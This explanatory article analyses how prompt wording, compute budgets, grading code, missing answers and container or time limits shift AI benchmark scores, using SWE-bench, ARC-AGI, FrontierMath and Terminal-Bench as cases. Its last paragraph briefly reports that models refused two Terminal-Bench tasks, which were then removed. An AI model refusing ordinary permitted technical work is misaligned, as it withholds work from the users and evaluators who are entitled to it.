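On GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together, someone who finds a fault or wants a new feature can report it in an issue. Someone with a solution submits a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers can merge into the code. To build SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 projects written in Python. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that also changed the project's tests. They then ran the new tests before and after applying the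 rest of the change, and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

An issue has to make sense to a maintainer who doesn't know the writer, and many projects provide a template that asks for particular details. The issues in SWE-bench average 195 words. Two later versions give the agent even clearer instructions. For SWE-bench Verified, 93 professional developers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks and removed those with vague descriptions or unsuitable tests, which left 500. SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of 731 tasks, adds a list of requirements that describe the behaviour the tests check.

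### What programmers type

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared the tasks in Verified and Pro with 718 requests that programmers had typed to coding agents. The requests came from a public collection described in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). It contains the logs of open-source developers who installed a tool that records their sessions, so it may not represent programmers inside companies.

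Kim and colleagues sorted the content of each real request and each benchmark task into categories. A bug report can contain the problem, the behaviour the user wants, steps to reproduce the problem, details of the environment (such as the operating system and software versions) and additional information such as links. A feature request can contain the feature, the motivation for it and additional information. They found that 88% of real requests contained only the problem or the feature, with or without additional information, compared with 7% of benchmark tasks.

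| Information | Real requests that include it | Benchmark tasks that include it | Average change in score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes: desired behaviour | 5% | 74% | −8 points |
| Bug fixes: steps to reproduce | 9% | 67% | −1 point |
| Bug fixes: environment | 3% | 26% | +1 point |
| Bug fixes: additional information | 27% | 48% | −2 points |
| Feature requests: motivation | 9% | 96% | −3 points |
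| Feature requests: additional information | 30% | 53% | +1 point |

Length is a poor measure of this difference. The real requests averaged 1,427 characters, not far below the 1,672 of the coding benchmark with the shortest descriptions, probably because some users paste in long error messages or code.

The 88% also describes only requests that people typed, and agents receive other kinds too. Kim and colleagues started with 1,589 opening requests and discarded more than half, mostly because a language model had written the text or another tool had added to it. The largest discarded group was plans drafted by the coding agent Claude Code. A programmer who has one model expand a short request into a plan before another carries it out may see a smaller drop in performance than the results below suggest.

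### The same tasks with less information

To measure the effect on scores, Kim and colleagues rewrote 381 benchmark tasks, 192 of them bug fixes and 189 feature requests. The language model GPT-5.4 sorted each task's text into the categories, so that the researchers could leave out whole categories. It then rephrased the text as casual commands, the most common style among the real requests, without changing code, error messages or file paths. In the realistic version, about three-quarters of the tasks kept only the problem or feature, and the rest also kept the additional information. The project's code and the tests stayed the same, so the comparison was paired.

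One task concerns Sphinx, a documentation generator, which had stopped with an error because it treated two glossary entries for "mysql" as duplicates even though their capitalization differed. The full version of the task covers all five categories: the error, what should have happened, how to reproduce it, the environment and some further context. The realistic version is a single command, "Fix the glossary duplicate-term error caused by different casing", followed by the error message. The agent has to work out whether Sphinx should treat the two spellings as separate terms or accept the duplicate without an error. Some feature requests are even shorter. One for Django, a web framework, reads in full "Add a `skip-checks` option to the `runserver` command."

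Kim and colleagues ran seven models three times on each version, all in the same simple scaffold. Every model scored lower on the realistic requests, by 6.4 points on average. The drop ranged from 4.0 points for MiniMax M3 (34.1% to 30.1%) to 8.0 for DeepSeek V4 Pro (53.9% to 45.9%). The average drop was 9.1 points for bug fixes and 3.7 for feature requests. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second on the realistic requests, overtaking Qwen3.7 Plus, which cost about two and a half times as much per task.

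The casual style had little effect on scores. When four of the models received rephrased tasks that kept all the information, their scores on bug fixes were unchanged on average, and their scores on feature requests fell by 1.8 points, which could be due to chance. The researchers then removed one category of information at a time. For bug fixes, removing the additional information, the environment and the steps to reproduce lowered scores by only 1.8 points in total, but removing the desired behaviour lowered them by another 8.0. An agent can often find the faulty code by searching the project, but the code doesn't show what the user wants. A feature request already describes the desired behaviour, which may explain why shortening it lowered scores less. Removing the motivation lowered scores by 3.4 points on average, but most of that drop came from a single model.

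The full benchmarks may overstate performance by more or less than 6.4 points. Kim and colleagues needed tasks that covered every category of information so that they could remove any of them, but the average benchmark task covers only 2.9 categories. Tasks with less information to remove would probably show a smaller drop. However, the problem statements in the short versions still come from carefully written issues, and users may describe their problems more vaguely.

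The tests require the behaviour that the original developers chose, so an agent may fail because it made a different but reasonable choice where the short request gave no guidance. Some users would be happy with that choice, while some maintainers would reject code that passes every test.

### Stronger models and follow-up questions

The study left out the strongest models of its time, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, and did not let the agents ask the user questions. Two studies from October 2026 partly address these limitations, but both use simulated users, who tend to be more cooperative than real ones.

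In *UserSWE*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested 11 agents on 72 tasks in which a simulated user opened with an incomplete request and added information over up to eight turns. Claude Fable 5.1 had solved 31.9% of the tasks after the first turn, more than any other agent, and 76.4% after the eighth. GPT-6 Astra went from 12.5% to 81.9%, the highest final score. The first-turn scores are low partly because 22 of the tasks contain a second problem that the user mentions only in a later turn. If all the first-turn successes came from the other 50 tasks, Fable solved 46% of those and Astra 18%. On a separate set of 42 ordinary benchmark tasks with full descriptions, Fable scored 78.6% and Astra 61.9%. The tasks differ, so these gaps can't be attributed to the requests alone, but they give no reason to think that the strongest models are unaffected by missing information.

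The scores after eight turns are also inflated by feedback from the tests. Wu and colleagues ran the tests after every turn and based the simulated user's next message partly on the results. The agent therefore learned about its most serious remaining failure, which a real user might not have noticed.

The simulated users also varied in how well they described the problem, in proportions that matched a company's logs of real sessions. Developers opened with both a clear description and a correct idea of the cause in only 19% of those sessions. When Wu and colleagues gave four agents a user who was always clear and correct, three of them solved the same 50 tasks more efficiently. GPT-6 Astra, for example, needed an average of 2.5 turns instead of 2.9. The fourth, Kimi K3, did slightly worse.

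Missing information lowers scores far more when the agent has no existing code to learn from. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks based on jobs from the freelancing site Upwork, in which the agent has to write new software from an incomplete request. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks with no client to ask, 49% when it could question a simulated client before starting, and 75% when it had the full requirements from the beginning. GLM-5.3 Flash scored 5%, 39% and 71% under the same conditions. Asking questions recovered more than half of the points each model lost to incomplete requests, but left gaps of 26 points for Luna and 32 for Flash.

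The lowest scores partly reflect the automatic tests, which can only run a program that takes its inputs and returns its outputs in a particular form, even though a client might accept another. The middle scores may be optimistic, since the simulated client had every requirement in writing and another model checked each reply before the agent saw it. Of the nine models that Li and colleagues tested with questions allowed, GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 67%. They didn't test it with the full requirements, so the size of its gap is unknown.

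### The tester's own prompt

Testers also decide how to present a task to the model, and they can try several ways before publishing their results. Users can't easily do this because they rarely know the right answer in advance, and a product adds its own standing instructions to whatever they write.

In December 2023, Google's Gemini Team (2023) announced in *Gemini* that its model Gemini Ultra was the first to beat human experts on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, scoring 90.0% to the experts' 89.8%. To get that score, the team had the model write out its reasoning 32 times for each question. If enough of the 32 answers agreed, the team used that answer. Otherwise, it used the answer the model gave without writing out any reasoning. Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% with the standard prompt, which shows the model five solved examples and asks for an answer.

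The choice of method also decided which company came first. With the five examples, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4% and Gemini Ultra 83.7%. With 32 chains of reasoning, GPT-4 scored 87.3% and Gemini Ultra 90.0%. Little of Gemini's gain came from the extra computing power alone. Taking the most common of the 32 answers raised its score only from 84.0% to 85.0%, and the rule for falling back on the direct answer added the other 5 points. The Gemini Team published both scores, but a user who asks the model a question once doesn't get the benefit of the 32 attempts or the rule.

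Current models are still sensitive to such choices. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) examined eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. On one task, identifying attack techniques, it compared a plain prompt, one with solved examples and one with instructions to reason step by step. The difference between a model's scores with its best and worst prompts was 7 points for the median model and 40 for the most sensitive one. This was partly because the grading program read only the last line of each response, so a model could name the right techniques in its reasoning and get no credit.

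The way a program extracts the answer from a response can matter more than the prompt. The same responses from Primus-Merged scored 0.3% on a benchmark when the whole response had to match the correct answer, and 80.0% when the response only had to begin with it. GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on another benchmark because the test limited answers to five tokens, which was below the service's minimum, so every request failed. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

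Other faults raised scores instead of lowering them. On a task about the causes of software vulnerabilities, the program could read only two of the model Gemma-4's 1,000 answers. It left out the rest, and because both readable answers were correct, Gemma-4 scored 100%. This is the same choice as leaving rejected photographs out of an eye-screening study, with a more extreme result. Counting the unreadable answers as wrong gives 0.2%, which is no more informative. When Berriche and colleagues standardised the prompts and the grading, Gemma-4 scored 70.9%.

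Using the same prompt for every model doesn't solve this, because models respond to prompts differently. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (Manik and Wang, 2026) tested seven open models on four benchmarks with three prompt styles, and the ranking of the models changed with the style. A large Gemma model with a plain prompt had the best overall result, but a smaller Gemma model did nearly as well with solved examples and step-by-step reasoning. Choosing the best prompt for each model separately introduces another source of inflation, although it seems fairer.

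### The best of several prompts

Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on a benchmark of 200 questions, and the model's true accuracy is 70% with every one of them. True accuracy here means the share it would get right in an unlimited supply of similar questions. With only 200, the measured score varies by chance, with a standard error of

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{200}} \approx 0.032,$$

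or 3.2 points. Publishing the highest of the 20 scores therefore inflates the result, just as publishing the best of several runs does. If the errors are independent and roughly follow a normal distribution, the highest of $k$ scores lies on average $m_k$ standard errors above the truth, where $m_k$ is 0.56 for two prompts, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. In this example the inflation is

$$m_{20}\,\sigma \approx 1.87 \times 3.2 \approx 6 \text{ points},$$

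so the tester would report about 76%, although the winning prompt is no better than the others.

In practice, the errors are not independent, because the tester uses the same 200 questions for every prompt. If the questions happen to be easy, all 20 scores rise together, and this shared luck doesn't help one prompt beat another. Only questions that the model gets right with one prompt and wrong with another can do that. If $d$ is the share of questions on which two prompts typically differ in this way, the inflation from picking the best becomes

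$$m_k\sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}.$$

With independent errors, two prompts would differ on 42% of the questions, and the inflation is again 6 points. If they differ on 21 of the 200 questions (10.5%), the inflation is about 3 points. If the model gets the same questions right with every prompt, there is no inflation. With 20,000 questions instead of 200, even independent errors would add only 0.6 points.

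The tester can remove this inflation by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting its score on another. The winning prompt's luck on the first set doesn't carry over to the second, so its average score there is the true 70%. The Gemini Team did this for one part of its method, using separate validation questions to decide how many of the 32 answers had to agree. However, the tester needs more questions. Splitting the original 200 in half would leave 100 for the final score and raise its standard error to 4.6 points.

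Real prompts usually differ in quality, so the highest-scoring one may lead partly because of luck and partly because of better wording. Scoring it on a separate test set removes the luck but keeps the benefit of the wording, which is appropriate for a company that will use that exact prompt in its product. The score can still be too high for people who write their own prompts. To estimate their results, a tester needs a sample of real requests, chosen without regard to how well the model handles them.

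## OpenAI's o3 with a large and with an ordinary computing budget

Gemini Ultra set its record on MMLU using 32 chains of reasoning per question. Developers have since built reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before every answer, and the computing power behind a score can now vary by a factor of a hundred or more. OpenAI's o3 shows how much this can affect a score. OpenAI presented the model in December 2024 with a very large computing budget and released a model of the same name four months later. The same outside testers ran both models on the same puzzles.

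### Longer reasoning, more samples and a vote

The simplest way to use more test-time compute is to let the model write for longer before it answers, so it can notice a mistake and start again. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, a June 2025 post by the nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, describes two other techniques. A developer can build a better chain of reasoning out of several, for example by having a second model grade the steps, or run the whole process many times and choose among the answers by vote. Laboratories don't publish exactly what they do, but as they combine these methods, accuracy rises and efficiency falls steeply.

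To see what a vote does, take a task that a model gets right 60% of the time, and suppose that its wrong answers are all the same. With three samples, the right answer wins if at least two of them are right. The chance of three right answers is $0.6^3$, or 21.6%, and the chance of exactly two is $3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4$, or 43.2%, so the vote succeeds 64.8% of the time. For any odd number of samples $n$ and any chance $p$ of a right answer, the vote succeeds with probability

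$$V_n(p) = \sum_{j=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\, p^j (1-p)^{n-j}.$$

On a task that the model usually gets wrong, voting makes things worse, because the wrong answer wins more reliably. Here is a benchmark of three tasks, which the model gets right 90%, 60% and 40% of the time:

| Samples | Easy task | Medium task | Hard task | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 60% | 40% | 63.3% |
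| 3 | 97% | 65% | 35% | 65.7% |
| 5 | 99% | 68% | 32% | 66.4% |
| 25 | 100% | 85% | 15% | 66.7% |
| 101 | 100% | 98% | 2% | 66.7% |

The first four extra samples add about 3 points, and the next 96 add 0.3. The score can't go above two-thirds, however many samples the tester takes, because the right answer is the most common one on only two of the three tasks. Real tasks also have a limit, but it is often higher. If the wrong answers differ from one another, the right answer can win with much less than half of the votes, so voting helps on more tasks.

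Voting also differs from pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. With five samples of the medium task, there is a 99% chance that at least one is right, but someone who can't tell which one has to rely on the vote, which has a 68% chance of being right.

Scores also typically level off as a model's thinking time increases, according to the notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

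### Two runs of o3-preview

Each ARC-AGI-1 task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver has to work out that rule and apply it to a new grid. Two people who tried the benchmark's private tasks scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

OpenAI asked ARC Prize to test its new model, now known as o3-preview, at two levels of compute. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the results on 100 tasks that are not public:

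| | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per task | 6 | 1,024 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens in total | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Estimated cost per task | $26 | $4,560 |
| Time per task | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

Both runs used the same model and tasks, but the larger one used about 172 times as much compute. Dividing the tokens by the number of samples gives roughly 56,000 per sample in both runs, so almost all the additional compute went into more samples rather than longer ones. Scores also rose on a second set of 400 public tasks, from 82.8% to 91.5%, which makes it unlikely that the rise on the first 100 was luck.

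At the estimated prices, the larger run cost about $453,000 more than the smaller one and solved about 12 more tasks. That is about $38,000 for each additional task, compared with the roughly $5 a task that ARC Prize had paid people.

These dollar figures are rough, because OpenAI never sold o3-preview. In March 2025 ARC Prize revised its original estimates by pricing the tokens like those of o1-pro, an older and more expensive product, and in December 2025 it switched to o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens. Its June 2025 post predates the second change and so lists the smaller run at $200 a task. The ratio between the two runs' costs doesn't depend on the token price.

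ARC Prize accepted only the 75.7% score for its public leaderboard, which limited spending to $10,000 per run. It also published the 87.5% score with the cost beside it, but a reader who saw only the percentage could mistake it for a result achieved on an ordinary budget.

### The released model

OpenAI released o3 to customers in April 2025. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium effort on the 100 tasks. The medium-effort score is 34.5 points below the 87.5% from December.

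The difference in scores can't be attributed to compute alone. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. It could take in images, which the preview couldn't, and was tuned for chat and other products. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training tasks, but did not train the released model directly on the benchmark. OpenAI also said that customers would not get the level of compute available to the preview. Any of these changes could have affected the score, and nobody has run the experiments that would separate their effects.

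The 12-point gap between low and medium effort is better evidence of the effect of compute, because both scores come from the same model. The gap may understate that effect, because at medium effort o3 returned answers to only 93 of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. Of the answers it returned, 57% were right.

The cause of the difference hardly matters to a customer, though. Someone who read about the 87.5% score in December and bought access in April got a model that scored 53% at medium effort. The December score was a very loose upper bound on the performance they received.

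### The answers that never came back

ARC Prize also tested the released o3 at high effort. The model returned answers for only 37 of the 100 tasks, and 82% of those answers were right. ARC Prize refused to put this score on the leaderboard, though it looks close to the preview's best result.

ARC Prize found that o3 was right more often on tasks it finished quickly, and that weaker settings also tended to fail on the tasks that returned no answer. Leaving out the missing answers therefore removed mostly hard tasks, which can inflate the score, just as leaving out rejected photographs can inflate the measured accuracy of an eye-screening system.

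Suppose a system returns answers to a share $r$ of the tasks and gets a share $a$ of those right, and would have got a share $b$ of the others right if it had finished them. Its full score would be $ra + (1-r)b$, so the score on returned answers alone is too high by

$$a - \big[ra + (1-r)b\big] = (1-r)(a-b).$$

There is no inflation if the system returns an answer for every task, or if the missing tasks are no harder than the rest. Of the 37 answers o3 returned, about 30 were right, so its score on all 100 tasks could have been anywhere from about 30%, if it would have failed all 63 missing tasks, to about 93%, if it would have solved them all.

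By June, ARC Prize had a publishable score of 60.8% for o3 at high effort. If o3 again solved the 30 tasks it had solved in April, it got about 31 of the other 63 right, or 49%. The formula then gives $0.63 \times (0.82 - 0.49)$, or about 21 points of inflation. The partial score for OpenAI's smaller o4-mini was even more misleading. The model was right on 89% of the 29 tasks it returned answers for in April, but scored 58.7% in June.

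Scoring missing answers as wrong, as ARC Prize now does, can understate a model's ability. It would have given o3 about 30% at high effort, less than its 41% at low effort, even though the model was probably better at solving the puzzles with more time to think. This was partly because ARC Prize's software sent each request and waited for the complete answer, and at higher effort these requests kept timing out. OpenAI later offered a "background mode" for long requests. Until then, a customer who used the default connection would have had the same problem, so 30% was a better estimate of the performance that customer would have got than 82% or 60.8%.

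### FrontierMath

In its December announcement, OpenAI also reported that o3 scored 25% on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* that the released model scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April. Epoch AI's FrontierMath results normally come from 290 private problems, and with that many the standard error at 10% is less than 2 points, so chance can't account for the gap.

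Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold, more test-time compute or a different selection of problems. The change of model is another likely cause, since OpenAI described the released o3 as tuned for speed. As with ARC-AGI-1, several conditions differed at once. The evidence is weaker here because no two runs differed only in compute, so it isn't possible to tell how many of the 15 points came from extra compute.

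OpenAI's relationship to the benchmark made the discrepancy look worse. Our World in Data notes that the company had paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to some of the problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledged that many of the mathematicians who contributed problems hadn't known about the arrangement. This access makes a leak possible, but the different model and test setup could explain the gap without one.

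According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, the smaller o4-mini and the older o3-mini at high effort both beat the released o3 on this test, so a customer who chose o3 for mathematics because of the 25% score would have done better with a cheaper model.

### Scores and costs since then

Once a developer can buy extra points, a score means little without its cost. ARC Prize's June 2025 post puts this bluntly: "Naked accuracy scores are marketing, not science." The foundation now plots every model's score against its cost per task, and the useful models are those that no cheaper model beats. Its figures for ARC-AGI-1 show how quickly that line has moved:

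| Date | Model and setting | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $4,560 (estimate) |
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | $26 (estimate) |
| June 2025 | o3-pro, high effort | 59.3% | $4.16 |
| June 2025 | o3, high effort | 60.8% | $0.50 |
| June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash (preview) | 33.3% | $0.037 |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, maximum effort | 89.0% | $0.02 |

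In June 2025, o3-pro cost about eight times as much as o3 and did no better. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* records that thirteen months later, a small Chinese model matched the most expensive run of o3-preview for two cents a task, more than 200,000 times less. A factor of about 170 comes from the difference between o3-preview's own two budgets, since the expensive run used 1,024 samples and the other used six. Compared with the six-sample run, the newer model costs about 1,300 times less and scores 13 points higher. Some of the improvement may be because newer models have probably seen the benchmark's public tasks, which have been online for years.

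ARC-AGI-1 is now too easy to separate the best models. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and three versions of Gemini 4 all at 98.5%. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles, the released o3 scored 2.9% at medium effort, while GPT-6.2 scores 95.8%.

Increasing effort raises a model's score more on benchmarks where it has more room to improve. Going from low to maximum effort raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score by 5 points on ARC-AGI-1, from 84.0% to 89.0%, and by 15.4 points on the harder ARC-AGI-2, from 46.0% to 61.4%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that a stronger model gained little from going from high to maximum effort. It scored 97.5% at both settings on ARC-AGI-1, and 88.3% and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2.

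Published top scores still tend to come from the highest effort setting. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the three lower difficulty tiers of FrontierMath when Epoch AI ran the test, and The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* notes that every model in the comparison ran at maximum effort. Paying customers can usually select maximum effort today, whereas no customer could buy the computing budget used for o3-preview. Many will still work at whatever level a product sets by default.

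Lower effort doesn't always save money, either. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, and its scores depend on how many actions a model needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and total costs at six effort levels with two scaffolds. The standard scaffold carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The other, the provider adapter, keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories.

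| Effort | Standard scaffold | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Maximum effort was the cheapest setting with both scaffolds, probably because a game takes many moves and a model that reasons longer about each one wastes fewer of them. A grid puzzle needs only one answer, so extra reasoning can't save later moves. Going from low to maximum effort added 45 points with the standard scaffold but less than 1 with the provider adapter.

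Many users already have the more favourable condition in this case. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that ChatGPT and the company's coding product, Codex, both retain reasoning and condense long histories. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official scaffold, which did neither. With both settings on, it scored 38.3% and wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize's own results for GPT-6 Astra show the same pattern, and the foundation now reports results with both scaffolds.

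The choice between a provider adapter and a standard scaffold can still determine which model ranks first. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the provider adapter but 70.3% with the standard scaffold, where Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%.

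## Terminal-Bench with tight and with generous machine limits

A model can answer an exam question or solve a grid puzzle just by writing text, but on an agent benchmark it also gets a computer, where it installs software, runs programs and uses their output to choose its next step. This computer is separate from the hardware that runs the model, which is usually in the provider's data centre. The tester decides how much memory and processing power the computer has and how long the agent may use it. If it runs out of memory during an installation, the agent can fail a task it could otherwise complete.

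Anthropic measured the effect of these conditions on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks such as compiling code, training a small model or configuring a system. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each task has a written instruction, a container to work in, tests that check the result, and a reference solution showing one valid approach.

### How a container limits a program

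A container is a closed-off part of a computer. Programs inside it can access only their own files and use only as much of the machine as the operator allows. Every attempt at a task can start from the same setup, and an agent that deletes the wrong file does not damage anything outside the container.

For memory, the operator sets a guaranteed allocation, which the machine reserves for the container, and a limit, which is the most the container may use. Between the two, the container can use memory that other containers don't need. If it goes over the limit, the system kills it and the agent crashes. Processor time has the same two settings, but a container that reaches its processor limit only slows down, so the agent may miss its deadline. As iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings* explains, the system rations processor time in periods of 100 milliseconds, so a container limited to half a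 processor can run for 50 milliseconds and must then wait for the next period.

Agents are hard to fit under a memory limit because they need a lot of memory in short bursts. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recorded the memory use of the coding agent Claude Code every second during 144 runs on programming tasks, with no limit in place. The agent's own software needed about 185 MB. When it ran tests or installed packages, use rose to between 500 MB and 2 GB and then fell back. In the most extreme case, a task from a medical imaging library, use averaged 264 MB, with a peak of 4,060 MB that passed within seconds.

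A limit near the average would kill such an agent at its first large test run, and the agent would lose all its work. A limit at the peak would leave more than 90% of the memory idle nearly all the time. Zheng and colleagues estimate that a computer with 128 GB of memory has room for only 32 to 64 agents if each gets its peak requirement, although the processors would be mostly idle. A company that runs many agents on one machine therefore saves money by setting tighter limits than a benchmark tester would.

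### Six settings on Terminal-Bench 2.0

Each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 has a recommended amount of memory and processing power. When Anthropic first ran the benchmark, its container software treated the recommendation as both the guaranteed allocation and the limit, so a momentary spike in usage could kill a container. As many as 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of which had nothing to do with the model's ability, and the scores didn't match the public leaderboard. The leaderboard's maintainers used a more lenient service that let containers temporarily exceed the recommendation.

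Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six settings, from strict enforcement to no limit at all, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks each time. It gives error rates for three of the six:

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | about 2 points higher |
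| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

The 6-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01). The first 2 points could easily be due to chance, since a difference at least that large would occur about 40% of the time even if the extra resources had no effect on success.

Fewer crashes can't account for the whole rise in success. Each prevented crash adds at most one success, so if errors fall by $\Delta E$ points and success rises by $\Delta S$ points, at least $\Delta S - \Delta E$ points must have come from runs that would not have crashed even under the tight limits.

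As memory was raised to three times the recommended amount, errors fell by 3.7 points but success rose by only about 2, so many of the runs that no longer hit an error still failed the task. Anthropic found that the agent had often reached the memory limit while pursuing an approach that wasn't going to work. Over this range, the extra memory made the test more reliable without making it noticeably easier.

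Beyond that point, errors fell by another 1.6 points but success rose by almost 4. At least 2 of those points came from runs that had not crashed under the tighter setting. With looser limits, the agent could install large packages, start resource-heavy programs and run test suites that needed a lot of memory. Extra processing power may also have contributed, because a program that is slow but doesn't crash doesn't show up as an infrastructure error. Two of the tasks that gained most from extra memory were compile-compcert, which involves building a compiler, and rstan-to-pystan, which involves moving a statistical model from one programming language to another.

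Anthropic found an effect in the same direction with its other models, though the size varied. It has not rigorously tested other companies' models. The threshold of about three times the recommendation is specific to this benchmark. It depends on the benchmark's memory recommendations, which could have been higher or lower, and another set of tasks would have a different threshold.

### Two ways to fit a Bayesian network

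The task bn-fit-modify shows how a memory limit can favour one model over another. The agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities influence which others, with probabilities attached. Some models start by installing the usual Python packages for data science (pandas, networkx, scikit-learn and their dependencies). This works well when memory is generous, but under a tight limit the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution.

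The agent can also write the mathematics itself, using only Python's standard library. Fitting the simplest kind of network is mostly counting. If the grass was wet on 180 of 200 rainy days, the estimated chance of wet grass given rain is 90%. A short program can do these calculations in very little memory, and some models take this approach without prompting.

Suppose model A always installs the packages and model B always writes its own code, but B makes a mistake in one attempt out of five. A scores 100% on this task with generous limits and 0% with tight limits, while B scores 80% with either. Both results are correct, so a company that runs its agents in small containers should choose B, and a programmer with a powerful workstation should choose A.

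### The smaller effect on SWE-bench

In Anthropic's SWE-bench comparison, five times the baseline memory raised the score by 1.54 points, much less than the gain on Terminal-Bench. Anthropic expected this because SWE-bench tasks need fewer resources. An agent that fixes a bug in an existing project mainly reads files, edits a few lines and runs tests, whereas a Terminal-Bench task may require it to build a large program or train a model. The two experiments also covered different ranges, since only the Terminal-Bench experiment removed the limit entirely.

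A difference of 1.54 points is also close to what chance could produce. If Anthropic's model varied as much between runs as the models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested on 500 tasks, a run of its 227 tasks would have a standard deviation of about $1.5\sqrt{500/227} \approx 2.2$ points. With ten runs at each setting, the standard error of the difference between two settings would be

$$2.2 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{10}} \approx 1.0 \text{ point}.$$

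The measured effect is about one and a half times that. Scores rose with each increase in memory, which makes luck a less likely explanation than if only two settings had been compared.

### Time limits

Terminal-Bench 2.0 also limits the time for each task, and these limits probably lowered scores more than the memory limits did. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a score of 82% with the standard time limits. Each task was guaranteed the recommended resources and was killed only if it exceeded three times that amount. When Anthropic raised the time limit to four hours, roughly four times the usual, the score rose to 92.1%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from 68.3% to 75.3%.

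These gains of 10 and 7 points are not the effect of time alone, because Anthropic also switched to repaired versions of some tasks. Terminal-Bench (2026) had reported faults in 28 of the 89 tasks, including eight with too few resources for at least one valid approach to finish consistently.

A wall-clock time limit also makes the score depend on the speed of the service that runs the model. If the model's output arrives slowly, the agent completes fewer steps before the deadline. In a public record on Harbor, the site that stores the benchmark's runs, Claude Opus 4.7 reached the 15-minute time limit on a statistics task that GPT-5.5 finished in under 9 minutes. Anthropic noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because its service was slower when traffic was heavy, though it didn't measure this. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) used a faster service tier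 for Terminal-Bench and reported it because speed can affect the score, but didn't test how much the faster tier helped.

### Eight hours for every task

Terminal-Bench 4.0, released in August 2026, largely removed these limits from the test. Following Anthropic's method, the Terminal-Bench team ran the tasks with far more resources than they needed, then chose settings low enough to be reasonable but high enough not to change the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the strongest models rarely or never reach. Claude Sonnet 5 still ran out of time on some attempts. It used 21.6 billion tokens over the benchmark, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

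In Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), Justin Bauer, who reviewed tasks for the benchmark, explains the change. He says agents could do some tasks in the previous version but failed them because "the budget did not cover it". From the outside, these failures look the same as failures on tasks that are too hard.

The update also changed the order of the leading models. On version 3.0, the Terminal-Bench team reported 34.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 33.8% for Claude Fable 5. On version 4.0, Fable 5 scored 44.5% and Sol 37.3%. Fable 5 had used about twice as many tokens as Sol on the older version, so longer time limits may well have helped it more. However, the two versions' scores aren't directly comparable, because the team also removed eight of the 74 tasks, including two that models had refused to do, and repaired others.

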